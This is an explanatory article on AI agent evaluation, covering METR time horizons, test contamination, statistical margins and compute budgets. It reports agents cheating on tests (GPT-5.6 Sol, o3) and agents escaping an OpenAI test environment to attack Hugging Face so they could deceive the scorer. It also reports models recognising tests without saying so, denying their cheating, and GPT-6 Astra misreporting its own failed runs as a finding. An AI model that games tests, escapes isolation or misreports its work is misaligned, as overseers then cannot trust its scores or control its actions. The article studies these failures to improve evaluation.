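METR then times skilled people as they attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. About four people typically attempt each task, but METR had no usable timings for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

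Next, the model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The constant *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability *q* gives

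$$t_q = t_{50} \times 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

where $t_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and its log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. The task therefore has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, which makes the 80% horizon about 2 hours.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. So a shop can't conclude from a 10-hour horizon that an agent can be trusted with a five-minute refund.

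Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 10-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent works for 10 hours. Its chance of success can vary between tasks of similar length, so it doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every 10-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

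METR compares its timed participants to new hires or freelancers, because they know little about the project beforehand. An employee who knows the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take that person much less than two hours. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Similarly, software maintainers in a METR study rejected many repairs that had passed the tests.

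### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain partly because there were few tasks of the longest lengths, and the human completion times for those tasks were more often estimates. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

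METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. These figures depend on METR finding and rescoring runs in which a model cheated.

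People can check the trend's predictions against later results. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied slightly less than 20 hours. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast was much too conservative. The November result of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it isn't a clean test of either opinion.

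Models did less well when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary doesn't show how close the best designs came to being useful. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

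One explanation is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a program can check them. It may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. If this explanation is correct, progress on METR's checkable tasks will overstate progress on work whose results take that long to judge. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

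METR had already found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a buyer can't apply the 27-hour figure to legal work or customer service without first measuring the horizon for that work.

### Two re-analyses of the time horizon

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*, that all the models share:

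$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

A more elaborate version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and allows for related tasks being similar.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The new curves also predicted success better on data that Nguyen and Fithian had set aside, most clearly in the flat range.

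This finding mostly affects older models, such as GPT-4, whose horizon METR put at about 4 minutes. Current models have 50% horizons of many hours, where the straight line fits well. But the finding is another reason to distrust the 99% horizon of 3 minutes in the example above, because that figure comes from extending the straight line through the flat range.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR's method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it can't have built the growth into them. Nguyen and Fithian also find that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how difficult it is for AI, which supports measuring horizons in human time.

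The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead examines the times people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's guess, and leaves out people's failed attempts.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
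| Assume a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |

If an error of that size affected the 27-hour result, the true figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is more stable because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor does the same to every horizon, which leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

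An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR. If it did, its recorded times for the longest tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons most, and horizons would be growing faster than the published rate.

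The two re-analyses support the rate of growth more strongly than any single horizon estimate. But both use METR's own tasks, so they can't show whether a model with twice the horizon is any more useful at work.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks don't match performance in real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for real work and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The best model available from any company on September 1 had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that the horizons for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

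The ratios depend heavily on how Naam makes the comparison. Using the best model instead of matching models makes them about four times larger. The benchmark horizons are also converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than measured by METR, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios.

The companies' figures and METR's also measure different things. METR removes faulty tasks and checks that a solution is possible, while employees may ask for something impossible, explain it badly or lose interest halfway. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length. To complete 80% of all requests, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others. The agent in the earlier example has an 80% horizon of 2 hours on METR's kind of task, but its 80% horizon on employees' requests would be only 24 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally less, from 10 hours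 to about 6.6. If 20% of requests failed for such reasons, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

The horizon also depends on whose speed is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's researchers would finish a task four times faster than METR's newcomers, 24 minutes on METR's scale becomes 6 minutes on theirs. The same agent would have a horizon of 2 hours on one measure and 6 minutes on the other, a 20-fold gap. The 15% and the factor of four are assumptions, but they show how a large gap could arise without any error in METR's measurements.

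Naam is still right to warn that anyone who reads a two-hour time horizon as "the agent can do two hours of my work" will expect far too much. METR gives a similar warning and does not claim that the time horizon forecasts office work, so the measure is misleading mainly when people use it that way.

Naam's claim about growth is potentially more damaging. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons at work were always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, a company could divide the benchmark horizon by 33, but that doesn't work if the ratio changes over time. A constant share of impossible requests can't explain the slower growth, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Employees may have given the agents harder work as the models improved,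 which would hold the success rate down. Progress may also be slower on messy work than on tasks that a program can check, as METR's judgement tasks suggest. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

In an addendum, Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that some tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Outsiders can't easily check the last objection, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The published assessment suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, but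 it gives readers little evidence for checking horizons against work there.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could make their data far more useful by publishing results grouped by task length, along with the reasons for failure and how they estimated the time a person would need for each task. Analysts could then remove the impossible requests and compare the same model on similar tasks.

### The same research task with two models

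METR has also tested whether a newer model helps people get more done. In the pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further).

Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed, participants also couldn't selectively withhold work, as developers had in METR's second trial, undermining it.

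The pilot shows that the newer model was more useful on this task, but two models are too few to test a ranking, since a random guess would get their order right half the time. A computer can also measure the task's result, as with the tasks on which AI already does best. If METR repeated the experiment with several models and less tidy tasks, it could plot the speed-up against the time horizon to find the figure an employer needs, which is how much extra work people get done for each doubling of the horizon.

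### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks. Researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure because someone would still have to find and correct the mistakes. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing. It then wrongly presented the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities.

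The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. METR found the same pattern, but these tasks came from a different organisation's everyday work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) finds that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Ranking first on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can take over this work.

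The index may still be useful for choosing between models. GPT-6 Astra tied for first on it in October and was also one of the two best models at Epoch's tasks. But with only six models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be due to chance, and results on 11 tasks from one research group are weak evidence about performance in other workplaces.

The standard is also demanding, since people's first drafts often need corrections too. The set of tasks changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so results from successive rounds can understate progress unless Epoch also reports scores on the old set.

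Epoch now partly automates those charts in its daily work. By recording how often staff have to redo a chart, it could check whether passing the test predicted good work.

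## Keeping tests from being leaked or cheated

Test scores can predict performance in use only if the model does the test tasks as it would for a customer. A model can instead score well because the tasks were in its training data, because it exploits a flaw in the scoring, or because it recognises the test and behaves differently. Making the tasks realistic doesn't prevent any of this. The online shop's replayed refund requests come from real customers, but a model can memorise them as easily as exam questions. An agent working in a copy of the order system also has more ways to interfere with its results than a model answering a quiz.

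### Hidden, replaced and varied tasks

Evaluators usually guard against contamination by keeping some tasks hidden. But they often have to run a company's model on the company's own servers, which discloses the tasks to the company. They then rely on its promise not to train on the tasks. Even developers who know only the topics of the hidden tasks can train on similar ones. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A developer could therefore have raised its model's time horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

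Regularly replacing tasks limits the damage from a leak, but people must write and review the new tasks and often collect new human baselines. Replacement also interrupts comparisons over time, because a change of tasks can look like progress, as the second version of Agents' Last Exam showed. Evaluators can correct for this by running the same models on both versions, though the extra runs add to the cost.

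Software can produce new versions of a task by varying its details. The shop could change the price, purchase date and return window in each refund case and have a program calculate the new correct refund, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Once someone has written the program, making more cases takes almost no extra work. But the method works only where a program can calculate the right answer, and a developer can still train a model on the general pattern.

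Rewording is an alternative for tasks whose answers can't be calculated. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, took 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. They scored four rewordings of each item, plus a longer simulated scenario, but not the original wording, because models may have memorised it. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of these versions still tested the original harm.

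When Emmerson and colleagues scored each item by its worst result across five versions instead of its average, the scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. This fall does not measure memorisation, because the worst of five results will be below average even for a model that has never seen the item. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each version safely would answer all five safely only 59% of the time.

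### Blind testing at NIST

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests. Some participants supply unpublished data and a task, and others submit models. According to NIST's road map (2026), the agency tests the models in an isolated environment to keep the data out of their training. Data owners learn how leading models perform on their problem without publishing the data.

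The programme began with three tests, and lower scores are better on all of them. By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one unnamed example model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Cases | Example model's score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Tell from an image whether a device is in a single-dot, double-dot or no-dot state | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
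| Human genome | Decide whether software identified a set of genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genome score is an average error rate, and its name suggests that it is the plain average of the two kinds of error. If so, random guessing would score 0.5, and the example model did slightly worse than that.

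NIST's *AITE Overview* says the agency posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them. This would stop a company from submitting many variants and hiding the weak ones, as it can on Arena.

AITE is a good defence against contamination, but its first tests are narrow. Participation is voluntary, and all three tests ask for a short answer about images. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Short answers also give a model few ways to interfere with the scoring, but NIST notes elsewhere that agents that can run code have many more unintended ways to solve a task.

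### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

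| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR accepted none of these as a robust measurement. For example, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the agent might have solved anywhere from none to all of those four tasks, so its honest success rate lies between 40% and 80%, provided that the evaluator caught all the cheating.

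Dropping runs where the agent cheated gives the right answer only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that models may cheat more severely when stuck. If so, dropping those runs would remove mostly hard tasks and make the agent look better than it is. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

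METR normally counts cheating as failure, but Sol cheated so often that even the 11.3-hour figure depended heavily on which cheating runs METR had detected and how it had classified them. To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement was reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence of whether a new model has departed from it.

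### What the scoring rule should fix

Evaluators should decide how to treat cheating before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose whichever treatment gives the score they prefer. The rule should cover which actions are forbidden, who decides doubtful cases, and whether the evaluators will fix an exploited flaw and repeat the task, which recovers the missing data but takes time.

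Counting cheating as failure is the best choice for the main score, because a customer can't use a result that an agent obtained by breaking the rules. Evaluators should also report the score with cheating counted as success, as an upper limit. The scoring rule can set a maximum gap between the two scores, beyond which neither is useful. METR's highest estimate was at least 24 times its lowest, so almost any reasonable maximum would have ruled out the measurement. Evaluators should report the rate of cheating separately, because it is also a safety result.

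Instructions can change how often a model cheats. In a small experiment published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, OpenAI's older model o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task, and clearer instructions did not help. When the experimenter added a line warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, but it comes from one task and one model. The warning also reveals that the task is a test, and customers won't include one, so the lower rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

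### Isolated environments

Isolation is meant to keep an agent away from the answers, the grader and the outside world. It failed in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could deceive the scorer.

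OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in. It found that they behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the hardest 22%. Evaluators can remove some of this pressure by confirming that every task has a solution, unless they are testing whether an agent gives up when it should.

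Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October. An evaluator that gives agents a real attacker's tools therefore needs to be able to stop a run immediately, and should give up some realism if it can't.

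The refund shop can isolate its test more easily. The agent needs only the copied order system, and the grader can read payment records that the agent has no permission to change.

### Reading the records

Scores alone don't show whether an agent cheated to get the right answer, but evaluators can check by reading the transcript, the record of what the agent did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to search transcripts of the institute's cybersecurity tests for cheating. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, and how often models tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

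AISI found two easier checks unreliable: asking models about their behaviour and reading their written reasoning. When asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability result the institute publishes. This takes time, and even a good monitor leaves some errors. If an agent cheats in 20% of 200 runs and the monitor misses a tenth of those cases, four false successes remain. They would hardly affect an average over easy tasks, but they could greatly change a time horizon that depends on a few long tasks. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to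 examine closely.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Reading transcripts helps less with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well during a test leaves nothing suspicious to find. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked each model questions about where the transcripts came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the one from an evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best in its family.

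When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from GDPval, it almost always chose practical work over measuring performance. But when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it identified them as tests about 90% of the time. The tasks evidently look like real work, but something else about them lets the model recognize them as tests.

Because the researchers asked the models directly, these figures are best read as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, and how test-like a transcript seemed depended partly on which model had written it. Choosing different transcripts could therefore change the ranking of models.

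A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. In every model, a pattern in this activity separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of the answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so it does not prove that the models knew they were being tested.

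Heidari and colleagues also found that the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. But so few answers mentioned one that even perfect agreement could not have produced a correlation much above 0.4. The stronger evidence that evaluators can't rely on a model to report its suspicions is that most answers didn't mention a test.

A fall in how often a model says it is being tested is hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to tell testers at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

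### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence that test awareness changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got better safety scores. But a blatantly harmful request may prompt both the mention and the refusal, so the first need not cause the second. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers altered the internal signal for test awareness and changed how often models complied with harmful requests. These experiments are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour, though the alteration may have affected more than awareness.

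*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high score on EvalDetectBench therefore doesn't show that a model's safety results are false, but evaluators sometimes can't rule out that they are. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

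### Tests made from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies contained various kinds of misbehaviour. This method tests only one reply at a time, but it avoids a problem with replaying whole conversations, where the user's next message may not fit the model's new answer.

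When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would therefore pass almost every traditional evaluation but behave well in only about one in 20 real conversations. Such a model would be much easier to catch with simulated conversations, because it would rarely suspect they were tests.

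The simulations also gave useful forecasts. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, they predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tested with a set of deliberately challenging prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts of frequency were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulated and real software.

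Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and online services that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of those tools. When that model had only the basic set-up, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the model read-only access to services and records that few outside evaluators have: the original transcript, the code as it was at the time and past tool responses. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what it would be if the judge were guessing.

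Simulation is also poor at catching rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so evaluators still need deliberately difficult tests, even if models recognise them as tests.

### Secrecy and publication

Keeping a test private helps keep developers from training models on it, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. Reviewers could find the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks only because they could read the tasks. The re-analyses of METR's time horizons likewise used results METR had published. Outsiders can't check AITE's expert labels, so they have to trust that NIST and its data providers have found any errors themselves.

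Evaluators can split a test into public and hidden tasks of the same kind. Outsiders can check the public tasks for faults, and a model that scores much higher on those than on the hidden tasks has probably seen them or trained on similar material. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro did better on the hidden problems than on those OpenAI had access to, so there is no sign that access helped, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage. Evaluators can let independent reviewers inspect the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the tasks when they retire them.

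Secrecy is most justified for the tasks and answers, especially when the tasks themselves could help an attacker. It does little to protect the scoring method. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scoring worked, and if a grader fails once a model understands how it works, the grader needs to be fixed. Publishing the scoring rules and having people who know them try to fool the grader would reveal such weaknesses before a model finds them.

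## Statistics, reporting and shared standards

Even when a model hasn't cheated, a reader can't interpret a score of 80% without knowing how much of it could be luck, which harness ran the model, how many attempts the model had, how much compute it could use, what the run cost and what the test left out.

### Margins of error

Suppose a refund agent succeeds on 160 of 200 unrelated tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work, the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

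$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.80 \pm 0.055$$

The agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. If a rival scores 82% on 200 other tasks, the margin on the difference between them is larger, at about ±7.7 points, because luck affects both scores. A two-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that the rival is better.

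The comparison is usually more precise if both agents attempt the same tasks, because a hard task then counts against both. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the difference. If the rival alone solves *b* tasks and the first agent alone solves *c*, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the agents disagree on 12 tasks, with the rival succeeding on eight and the first agent on four, the margin of error falls to ±3.4 points. If they disagree on 60, with the rival succeeding on 32 and the first agent on 28, the margin is ±7.6 points, hardly better than with separate tasks. Pairing therefore helps most when the agents are similar, such as two versions of the same model.

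Suppose two agents each attempt the same 200 tasks once, and one leads by two points, or four tasks. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if the leader solves everything the other agent solves and four more tasks. Even then, if the agents were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same agent one time in eight, so a two-point lead cannot meet the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. Reducing the margin of error on the difference to two points would take about 3,000 tasks per agent with separate sets, or about 570 shared tasks if the agents disagreed on 6% of them.

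Related tasks make the margin wider. Suppose the shop wrote only 20 refund cases and had software produce ten versions of each. If results on versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 tasks provide as much information as 54 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for patients of the same clinician. The margin on a score of 80% is then almost ±11 points.

### The test's own items and the wider population

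The right margin also depends on what the score measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that could have been in the test. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of cases needs benchmark accuracy, but the shop needs generalized accuracy because its customers will send new requests.

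For *n* tasks with *K* runs each, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nK}}$$

where *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task and *B* is the variance between tasks. Suppose the agent always solves 140 of the 200 tasks, never solves 20 and solves the other 40 half the time. *W* is then 0.05 and *B* is 0.11.

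| Runs per task | 95% margin for the 200 test tasks | 95% margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 5 | ±1.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 points |

Extra runs on the same tasks can remove uncertainty about a model's performance on those tasks, but they barely reduce uncertainty about its performance on new ones. Reducing that uncertainty requires more tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

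Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here *p* is the chance that AI model *j* answers question *i* correctly, *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve.

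The researchers applied mixed models to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower margins of error. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the AI models.

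The method can also separate inconsistent answers from consistently hard questions. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions, but less when the models answered the same question repeatedly. Failures on tables are therefore easier to predict, like those of the refund agent that fails only on gift cards.

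The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution, and evaluators can check only some of them. No formula can correct for an unrepresentative test. Generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond describes performance on similar questions, which may differ greatly from a chemist's daily work.

### Scores at different computing budgets

A margin of error accounts for chance, but a score can also be low because the evaluator stopped the model too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by giving models far more computing than usual. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They counted computing in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When a model's history grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts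 so that the model could keep working.

| Benchmark | Usual limit per attempt, in tokens | Limit tested | Average gain above the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
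| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain amounts to about one and a half of them.

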